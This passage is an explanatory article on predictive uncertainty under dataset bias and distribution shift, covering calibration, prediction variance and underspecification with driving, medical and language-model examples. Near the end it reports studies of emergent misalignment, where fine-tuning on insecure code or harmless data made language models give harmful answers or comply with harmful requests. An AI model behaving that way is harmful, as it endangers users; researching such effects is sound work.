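# Predictive uncertainty under dataset bias and distribution shift

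## What are dataset bias, distribution shift and predictive uncertainty?

Predictive uncertainty is how far a model's output may be from the truth, or how likely it is to be wrong. Many machine-learning models give a numerical estimate of this uncertainty with each prediction. The estimate is easiest to get right for inputs that resemble the training examples. Deployed models also receive other inputs, because the examples developers can collect rarely match the situations the model is meant for. A systematic mismatch of this kind is called *dataset bias*. *Distribution shift* is the broader term for any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in deployment.

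For example, in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them unchanged on images of fog, rain, snow and night. An object detector draws a box around each car, bus, truck or person and attaches a class and a confidence. They scored the detectors by mAP50, an average over the four classes that rewards finding objects and penalises false boxes. At night the detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their daytime score. One of them, YOLO11m, fell from 0.68 to 0.32.

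Some of that fall should be discounted, because the average counts the four classes equally and the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so half the night score rests on 79 vehicles. Cars alone lost 22% to 34%. The night images also come from a different dataset than the daytime ones, so more than the light changed. The fog images come from that other dataset too, and there the detectors lost 3% at most, so the change of dataset may matter little. *BDD100K* (2018), which introduced the dataset used for the daytime images, compares detectors trained on equal numbers of images from different conditions within that dataset, and reports a much bigger gap between day and night than between city and non-city scenes. Night images may also be hard for any detector, whatever its training, but the training data clearly matter at least for traffic signs. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic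 Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025), day-trained models failed badly at night and recovered once the training set included night images, with the volume of data controlled.

### Data that are not i.i.d.

Much of learning theory assumes that examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution. An example pairs an input $x$, such as an image, with the correct output $y$. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) states the requirement for deployment as $P_{tr}(X,Y) = P_{te}(X,Y)$, the same joint distribution in training and in testing. When this holds, the error on held-out examples is a fair estimate of the error in use. Training examples can be i.i.d. without meeting this requirement. If a developer samples daytime driving footage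 at random and holds some frames back, the error on those frames is a fair estimate of the error in daytime, but not of the error in use if the car also drives at night.

Selection bias arises when the method of collecting examples favours some over others. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used university students as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, without using any signs of the disease.

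Correlated examples violate independence. One part of BDD100K has 278,000 training frames from 1,400 videos, about 200 per video, and another has 70,000 images from 70,000 videos. Neighbouring frames show the same street and often the same bus, so the larger set can easily have less variety. If a developer splits the frames at random into training and test sets, near-copies end up in both, and the test score overstates the model's performance.

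Sometimes a dataset lacks a whole subgroup. Dive into Deep Learning mentions a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups in which the face filled the image, because the training set had none. Daytime footage similarly lacks night scenes, and testing on held-out daytime frames cannot reveal the gap.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

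$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, which inputs occur | $P(y\mid x)$ | Images get darker; a bus is still a bus |
| Label shift | $P(y)$, how common each output is | $P(x\mid y)$ | Pedestrians become more common; each looks as before |
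| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$, the correct output for an input | Possibly $P(x)$ | New labelling rules count a minibus as a car |

Going from day to night is mostly covariate shift, but real shifts mix the types. For example, in Mahin and colleagues' data, people make up 9% of the labelled objects in the daytime test images and 29% in the night images. Terms like "temporal shift" and "environmental shift" describe the circumstances of a change, which the University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift* treat as largely separate from its type.

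The definitions also vary slightly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) defines label shift as a change in the labels while the distribution of inputs stays the same. In one of its examples, a mosquito bite is a nuisance in Europe but a possible malaria infection in parts of Africa. But if $P(x)$ stays fixed and $P(y)$ changes, $P(y\mid x)$ must change too, which is concept shift under the definitions in the table.

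Handling distribution shift requires some assumption about what stays fixed. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the distribution of images stays the same, but every "cat" is now labelled "dog" and vice versa. The unlabelled inputs look exactly as they did before, so no method that uses only inputs can detect the change, let alone correct for it.

*Out-of-distribution* (OOD) is a looser term, and researchers define it differently. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise its common use for any difference between two distributions, and separate four kinds of data it can refer to: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reserves the term, for most tasks, for inputs whose correct label is outside the training classes. Under that definition, a dark image of a bus at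 night is in-distribution if buses are a training class. Safety engineers also consider the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that an input can be outside the model's distribution but inside that domain. Night driving is an example if the model was trained only on daytime data but the car is sold for use at all hours. The term OOD also doesn't specify what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the starting state, the observations, the dynamics and the reward as possibilities.

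Vague definitions have spoiled experiments on out-of-distribution data. RVL-CDIP is a dataset of scanned documents whose creators never published definitions of its categories. According to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), later studies used receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution test documents, although the dataset's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. A classifier that confidently labeled a receipt "budget" would have been right, but the test would have counted its confidence as an error. It is safer to call an input out-of-distribution only according to a stated measure of its similarity to the training data.

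### Three quantities called variance

The literature uses "variance" for three different things.

*Noise variance* is the variance of the random error in the outcome. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the measured distances in its training data follow $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where $g$ is the true function and $\varepsilon$ is random error with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The noise is homoscedastic if $\sigma^2$ is constant and heteroscedastic if it depends on the input. Laser distance sensors have heteroscedastic noise, since their error usually grows with distance. A network with a second output can predict $\sigma^2(x)$ along with the distance.

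*Prediction variance* belongs to the training procedure. Train the network again on another sample $D$, or from another random seed $s$, and its prediction $\hat f_{D,s}(x)$ at the same input will differ a little. The spread is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,s}\big[\hat f_{D,s}(x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat f_{D,s}(x) - \mathbb{E}\,\hat f_{D,s}(x)\big)^2\Big].$$

From here on, "prediction variance" always has this meaning. *Estimation bias* is the gap $\mathbb{E}\,\hat f_{D,s}(x) - g(x)$ between the average prediction and the truth. For example, ten retrained networks might all estimate that a car is 40 metres away when it is 25 metres away. Their prediction variance is close to zero, and their estimation bias is 15 metres.

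There is also *variation of performance between settings*. YOLO11m scored 0.68 in clear weather, 0.69 in fog, 0.52 in both rain and snow, and 0.32 at night. These scores all come from one network trained once. Mahin and colleagues fixed the random seed at 42 throughout, so their results contain no information about prediction variance.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty*, from the Latin for dice, comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data does not remove it. Sensor noise is the usual example. *Epistemic uncertainty*, from the Greek for knowledge, comes from not knowing the true relation between input and output, and the right data or a better model could reduce it. Predictive uncertainty combines the two. The most common way to write the sum uses entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are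 equally likely. With $D$ for the training data and $J$ for the unknown facts about the true relation,

$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(Y\mid J, D)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(J;Y\mid D)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning $J$. The epistemic term, the mutual information, is the average amount by which learning $J$ would reduce the uncertainty.

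Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that epistemic uncertainty does not always shrink with more data, although textbooks and papers often define it as the part that does. The paper's example fits the driving case well. Let $x=0$ stand for day and $x=1$ for night, and let $J$ be a hidden fair coin flip. By day, the labels are random and unrelated to $J$. At night, the label equals $J$. After a million daytime observations, the uncertainty about the night label is still $\log 2$, or one bit. All of it is epistemic, and one observation at night removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The example is extreme, since real daytime footage does carry some information about the night, such as the shape of a bus. In a milder version, where a small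 share $\eta$ of the data comes from the night, the uncertainty stays almost as high until the sample size reaches the order of $1/\eta$.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss counts as aleatoric, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict it better than chance. The definition of epistemic uncertainty is more contested. Suppose the evidence leaves two candidate models, one certain that a dark shape is a pedestrian and the other certain that it is not. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is measured by how much the models disagree, but low if it is measured by how many models remain. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, describes both definitions and adds a third, based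 on how well the training data support the prediction.

### Confidence, calibration and abstention

A classifier usually outputs one probability per class, and its *confidence* is the largest of them, $\max_k p(y=k\mid x)$. These probabilities must sum to one across the available classes. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a postcode reader that is shown a squashed insect and must divide its probability among the ten digits because it cannot output "none of the above".

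*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, eight in ten should be right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

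The *Brier score* is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and its outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the others), averaged over classes and examples. Lower is better for both.

For example, a two-class model might output a confidence of 0.9 on each of 1,000 inputs. It is right on 900 of them before a shift and on 600 after it. In the last column, the confidence has been lowered to 0.6 to match the accuracy after the shift.

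| | Before the shift | After the shift | After, confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct out of 1,000 | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Calibration gap (ECE) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Matching the confidence to the actual accuracy lowers the Brier score from 0.33 to 0.24. The rest of the increase in the score comes from lost accuracy, which adjusting the confidence cannot restore.

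*Selective prediction* means answering only when the confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstaining or deferring, for instance to a human driver. With a threshold of 0.8, the model in the example answers all 1,000 inputs both before and after the shift, and its errors rise from 100 to 400. With the lowered confidence, it abstains on all of them, including the 600 it would have got right. No threshold can separate the right predictions from the wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence. More generally, a model can be calibrated without being useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model which always outputs the overall frequency of each class is perfectly calibrated, but its outputs give no information about any particular input.

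ECE can also be misleading for the five night-driving detectors. DETR's ECE was already 0.44 by day and rose to 0.58 at night. YOLOv8m's ECE improved slightly, from 0.020 by day to 0.014 at night, even though the share of buses it found dropped from 55% to 12% (seven of 57). This is possible because ECE is calculated only from the boxes that a detector draws, and a bus that it misses has no confidence score to include.

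## How can a model vary little on its training data and widely in deployment?

Prediction variance depends on the input. Training data can tightly constrain a model's output on inputs like the training examples but barely constrain it elsewhere. Retrained copies of the model then make similar predictions on familiar inputs and different predictions on unfamiliar ones. Linear regression is the clearest example because its prediction variance has an exact formula.

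### Least squares with an input that hardly varies

Suppose a linear model predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed and the wetness of the road. (Real stopping distance is not linear in speed, but that doesn't matter here.) The inputs and the outcome are centred, meaning that each averages zero in the training data, so the model needs no intercept. With one row of $X$ for each of the $n$ training examples, the outcomes are $y = X\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ holds the true slopes and the errors $\varepsilon$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares chooses the slopes that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data:

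$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y = \beta + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon.$$

The estimated slopes are the true slopes plus a weighted sum of the errors. Over new draws of the errors, the covariance matrix of that sum is $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top X(X^\top X)^{-1}$, which simplifies to $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. The prediction at a new input $x$ is $x^\top\hat\beta$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(x^\top\hat\beta\big) = \sigma^2\, x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x.$$

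The factor $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance: noisier outcomes give less reliable slopes. The matrix $X^\top X$ records how much the training inputs vary in each direction, summed over all examples. Its inverse is therefore small in directions where the inputs vary a lot and large where they hardly vary. The new input $x$ appears twice, so doubling its distance from the centre quadruples the variance. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the formula becomes

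$$\mathrm{Var}\big(x^\top\hat\beta\big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\frac{x_1^2}{s_1^2} + \frac{x_2^2}{s_2^2}\right).$$

Each term in the brackets is one input's squared distance from the centre, measured in training standard deviations. Its average over the training data is exactly 1, however little that input varies there.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with noise variance 1. Speed has a standard deviation of 1, but wetness has a standard deviation of only 0.01 because nearly all the roads were dry.

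| Input (speed, wetness) | Calculation | Prediction variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the training inputs | (1 + 1) / 1,000 | 0.002 |
| (1, 0), a faster car on a typical road | (1 + 0) / 1,000 | 0.001 |
| (1, 1), the same car on a wet road | (1 + 10,000) / 1,000 | about 10 |

The variance on the wet road is about 5,000 times the training average because the data barely constrain the second slope, the one for wetness. Its estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.2, compared with 0.03 for the first slope. If the estimated slope for wetness is too high by 3, predictions on the training roads move by about 0.03, which is hard to detect in noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the prediction on the wet road moves by 3.

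Held-out data from the same roads would not reveal the mistake, because it adds only $3^2 \times 0.01^2 = 0.0009$ to a mean squared error of about 1. With 1,000 held-out examples and normally distributed noise, the sampling error of the mean squared error is about 0.045. Collecting more of the same data helps slowly because the variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. Reducing it from 10 to 0.1 takes 100,000 examples from the dry roads, whereas ten extra examples with wetness at 1 or −1 would reduce it by the same amount.

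The direction in which the training data vary little can also be a combination of inputs. Suppose the inputs are darkness and headlight brightness, and drivers in the training data almost always turn on their lights in the dark. The two inputs rise and fall together, so the data constrain the sum of their slopes much better than the difference. On a dark road with the headlights off, the prediction variance can be very large, even though darkness and unlit headlights are each common in the training data. Checking the range of each input separately would not reveal the problem.

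The same thing happens in classification. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) describes a logistic regression in which one of two inputs hardly varies during training. Its effect is almost indistinguishable from that of the intercept, so both a low and a high coefficient fit the data. Once that input varies, models with these different coefficients separate the classes differently.

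In all these cases, the user of a linear model can calculate the variance without knowing the outcome at the new input, and so can see beforehand that a prediction for the wet road is uncertain. The calculated variance is correct only if the relation is linear and the errors are independent.

### Correlated examples

Errors are rarely independent when many examples come from the same drive, patient or speaker. Suppose a developer estimates a detector's error rate from $N = 10{,}000$ frames, with $m = 100$ frames from each of 100 drives. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors on two frames from the same drive, and assume that different drives are independent. Each frame then adds its own variance to the average and also a covariance with the other $m-1$ frames of its drive:

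$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the bracket is $1 + 99 \times 0.5 = 50.5$. Dividing 10,000 by 50.5 gives an *effective sample size* of about 198, so the frames carry as much information about the error rate as 198 independent frames would. Error bars scale with the square root of the variance, so those that assume independence are about seven times too narrow.

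Adding frames from the same drives hardly increases the effective sample size. With 1,000 frames per drive it is still just under 200, and it can never exceed the number of drives divided by $\rho$. Spreading the original 10,000 frames over 200 drives would nearly double it, to 392. At the same correlation, the 278,000 frames from 1,400 videos in BDD100K would be equivalent to about 2,800 independent frames, far fewer than the 70,000 images in the part of the dataset that has one image per video.

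Correlation within a drive also inflates the variance of estimated slopes. The inflation applies in full to the slope for an input that stays constant throughout a drive, as the weather often does, and is smaller for an input that changes from frame to frame, such as speed. So a developer with thousands of wet frames from only a few drives may still know little about wet roads.

A common remedy is to calculate error bars by resampling whole groups instead of single examples. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, did this for speech recognition, drawing speakers at random and keeping all of each speaker's recordings. Their error bars changed by only 3% to 4%, because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 speakers, an average of fewer than two each. The change could be larger for driving footage with hundreds of frames per video. The method also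 requires group labels, and another dataset in their study had no speaker identifiers.

### Underspecification in neural networks

Neural networks have far more parameters than the two slopes above, and the data usually leave many more directions in parameter space unconstrained. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other data, because held-out performance can't be used to choose between them.

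One of their simplest examples is a model of an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people initially grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is now the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ days and $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$ days both give growth of 0.1 per day, but about 6% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 30% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of $D$, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

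A second example comes from genetics, where many variants are nearly collinear, like darkness and headlights. Models that predict a trait from someone's genes often keep only one variant from each highly correlated group. D'Amour and colleagues used mostly British data to train 1,000 linear models of eye pressure that differed in which variants they kept. The models performed similarly on held-out British data, but their performance varied much more on a non-British population. The rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135, so choosing the model that did best on British data would barely have improved predictions for the non-British population.

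For deep networks, the researchers retrained the same pipeline several times, usually changing only the random seed, which sets things such as the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They first confirmed that the models performed almost equally on held-out data. Then they ran *stress tests*, which measure performance on a subgroup, on a shifted dataset, or on inputs altered in a way that should not matter. They checked how much the models' stress-test results differed, whether held-out performance predicted the differences, and whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

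#### Image corruptions

In the first case study they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one checkpoint pretrained on 300 million images. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet test images artificially corrupted at the highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

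| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation raised the spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies more than twentyfold. If their accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. The test set has 50,000 images, so chance differences in which images a copy gets right could account for a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would be more accurate on corrupted ones. Changes in brightness made little difference to the spread, so not every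 shift exposes large differences between copies.

Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. This disagreement matters more than the small spread in overall accuracy to a user who needs the right answer on one image.

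Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that without a shift, some seeds score higher than others largely because they get lucky on a finite test set. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, 60,000 training runs had test accuracies with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. But the top quarter of runs on one half of the test set beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other half. Jordan then calculated how much variance independent errors on each image would produce and attributed the excess to real differences between networks, which had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

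The same calculation for 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet gave a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 points, almost eight times as much, on sketches of the same kinds of object. The differences between retrained networks are still small in absolute terms. Jordan estimates that 50 runs would typically include a pair more than one point apart on sketches. In one exception, runs varied widely without any shift. Fine-tuning BERT-large, a language model from 2018, was so unstable on one task that the real standard deviation reached 2.08 points, ten times that of a smaller version.

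#### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues also fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, but the difference was still significant in a test that allowed for sample size ($p = 0.007$). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras and clearly different calibration on the fifth. A hospital with the new camera could therefore get different confidence levels for the same patients depending on the random initialisation.

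The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies of a classifier varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall, but chance could explain most of that. The spread was hard to attribute to chance for only one of the four skin types tested ($p = 0.03$), and one such result in four tests is not strong evidence.

The results were clearer for a model that used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its 15 versions differed in random seed and in the type of recurrent unit, the component that processes the record over time. D'Amour and colleagues shifted the time of day of every record and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about, so the timing and selection of tests reflect hospital routine as well as the patient's health. After these changes, performance fell and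 varied more between versions. The changes reversed many decisions in two versions that differed only in seed, but the reversals in each version were mostly for different patients or at different times.

### Failures that every retrained model shares

Underspecification explains why retrained models differ, but not everything that goes wrong under shift. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points, so choosing the best seed would have recovered only a small part of the loss. Any two copies that each misclassify 80% of the images must both be wrong on at least 60% of them, though they may choose different wrong labels.

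D'Amour and colleagues use the term *structural failure* for cases where the best model for the training distribution is wrong for deployment. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement and could contain information missing from the rest of the image. The most accurate model on such data has to use them, so every well-trained copy will learn to. The marks would be absent in deployment, where the model is supposed to help doctors reach that judgement. Retraining with another seed does not reveal this kind of error, because every copy makes it.

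With underspecification, by contrast, a good model may exist among those that perform equally well on held-out data, but nothing in the pipeline favors it. Developers can then add a requirement without losing accuracy on the training distribution. In the kidney example, a model without access to the time of day performed just as well on the original test data.

In practice both kinds of failure occur together, and the spread between seeds shows only one of them. Changing the seed also produces only some of the models that a pipeline could return. D'Amour and colleagues expect more variation if the optimiser, batch size or data representation is changed too. A small spread between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the model's behaviour.

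### Language models and other studies since 2025

Language models go through at least two stages of training. *Pretraining* teaches a model to predict text, and *fine-tuning* adapts it to a task or a style of response. Either stage can leave some of the model's behaviour undetermined. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main held-out test, but their performance varied much more on most stress tests, and the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning both made a difference. Held-out accuracy had almost no rank correlation (0.07) with accuracy on a test where word overlap between the sentences was misleading. It predicted robustness to spelling errors somewhat better, with correlations of about 0.4.

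More recent experiments have used enough seeds to show how outcomes are distributed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples for this task fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. On the test sentences, a model using the correct rule would score 100% and one using the cruder rule would score 0%. Among six-layer models, trained with 80 seeds per setting, most scored near 100% and some near 0%.

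An average can be misleading when results split like this. If half the models score 100% and half score 0%, the mean is 50%, which no model scores. A developer who trains one model sees only one of the two outcomes, and the training loss may give no sign of the other. Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of training loss across seeds was smooth and had a single peak. Greater capacity made the outcomes more divided in this case. Smaller models with three layers clustered around 70%, apparently because they couldn't learn either rule consistently.

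The researchers found a similar split in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after replacing its final attention layer and output layer with random weights and training it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new data, some of the 80 copies learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B, three times larger, learned the format reliably from the same mixture. This supports the idea that results vary randomly when a task is near the limit of what a model can learn, but it is not direct evidence about distribution shift, because the training data included the same kind of question.

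#### Differences hidden in pretraining

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) traced such differences to pretraining. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The cities appeared only as code numbers, so each model had to learn a map from the statements. They then fine-tuned every model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The out-of-distribution test mixed cities from the two regions.

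The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and their median accuracy on familiar combinations after fine-tuning was 0.89. On mixed combinations, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 models exceeded 0.30. Pretraining loss was almost useless for identifying those 15. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of them, about as many as expected by chance. Accuracy on familiar combinations correlated moderately with accuracy on mixed ones (0.51), but many models that failed on mixed combinations did as well on familiar ones as the models that succeeded. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had much less effect than changing the pretraining seed.

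The variation seems to come from differences in the models' internal maps of the cities. In a separate implementation of the experiment, Yang and Park supplied the cities' true coordinates inside the network, and accuracy on mixed combinations rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffled coordinates had no such effect. Training a poor model to copy a good model's internal representation also raised its accuracy, from about 0.07 to nearly 0.28, whereas training it to copy the good model's outputs did not. Models can thus agree on most of their training text while organising the underlying information differently, much as different slopes for wetness give similar predictions on dry roads.

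The cities task is artificial, but part of the result also held in Pythia, a family of language models that researchers have pretrained from different random seeds. In the 160-million-parameter version, copying the representation of a strong seed into a weak one raised accuracy on out-of-distribution two-step reasoning questions to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for copying in the weak model's own representation.

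Ordinary benchmarks can miss these differences. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 pretraining runs of Pythia models, found that accuracy on four standard tests was mostly consistent across models of the same size trained with different seeds. The two outliers, both with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in their training loss. The concern is therefore about behaviour that these tests do not measure.

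#### Differences that arise in fine-tuning

When fine-tuning data are narrow, the random seed can greatly affect how well a model performs on other kinds of data. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings. Six runs started from identical weights and differed only in seed. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

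The spread is larger on Common Voice partly because the test is harder, which leaves more room for differences. To separate this effect from that of the change of domain, the researchers divided the standard deviation across seeds by the mean error rate, which gave 1.1% on easy audiobooks, 4.7% on difficult audiobooks and 18.6% on Common Voice. The change of domain therefore seems to explain most of the increase. Three runs of a version of the model with four times as many parameters showed the same pattern, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points.

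The starting weights were identical, so the differences must have arisen during fine-tuning. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left at least 78% of the spread in the measures the researchers checked. This suggests that the order of the examples was responsible, although small random differences in how the hardware adds numbers may also contribute. Extending the training set to 960 hours with more varied speech reduced, but did not eliminate, the effect of the seed on most measures of fairness between groups of speakers. Going through the original data three times instead of once increased the spread.

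Error bars from a single training run don't show how much results vary between runs. In another dataset, the six runs' word error rates for Black speakers spanned 4.68 points, but the usual 95% interval for one run, calculated by resampling the test recordings, was only 1.76 points wide. That interval reflects only how the error rate would vary if the same model were tested on other recordings.

Fine-tuning can also change how safely a language model behaves on topics outside the new data. For example, training a model to write insecure code sometimes leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each and compared them with models fine-tuned on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds,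 and three with only one. This suggests that the seed matters, but a significant result for one seed and a non-significant one for the other does not prove that the seeds differ. For instance, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base lost 1.34 points on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 2.29 with the other, and only the second drop was significant.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times on the same harmless instructions, using different seeds, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on harmfulness across seeds. Some of that range came from randomness in generating the answers. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every case, and only the size of the increase varied.

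Tools for estimating uncertainty can have the same problem. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. The probes' performance varied more between seeds under larger shifts, although the overall pattern of decline was the same. Averaging over three datasets instead of one halved the standard deviation for one probe, from 0.10 to 0.05, so part of the apparent instability came from testing on too little data.

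Models can also disagree about individuals without any shift in the data. Across several medical tasks, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with equally good validation results gave conflicting predictions for the same patient. Larger models conflicted less because they were more accurate. The grammar experiment shows that size does not always reduce conflict, because a larger model can perfectly learn either of two rules that fit the training data equally well.

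## Why can estimated uncertainty stay low where the error is large?

Prediction variance measures how much the predictions of retrained models differ, so an error they all make does not increase it. Such errors are common, partly because developers restrict their models to make predictions more stable. In the stopping-distance example, this kind of restriction removes nearly all the variance on the wet road but leaves a large error.

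### A penalty that trades variance for bias

Least squares gave a very imprecise slope for wetness because the training roads were nearly all dry. A common remedy is *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on large slopes to the quantity that least squares minimises:

$$\hat\beta_\lambda = \arg\min_\beta\; \lVert y - X\beta\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

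Weight decay, a standard option when training neural networks, is much the same penalty on the network's weights.

When the inputs are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies each least-squares slope by $S_j/(S_j+\lambda)$, where $S_j$ is the sum of squares of input $j$ over the training examples. In the example this sum is 1,000 for speed but only 0.1 for wetness. A penalty of $\lambda = 10$ therefore keeps 99% of the slope for speed and 1% of the slope for wetness. The prediction variance at (1, 1), the faster car on a wet road, becomes

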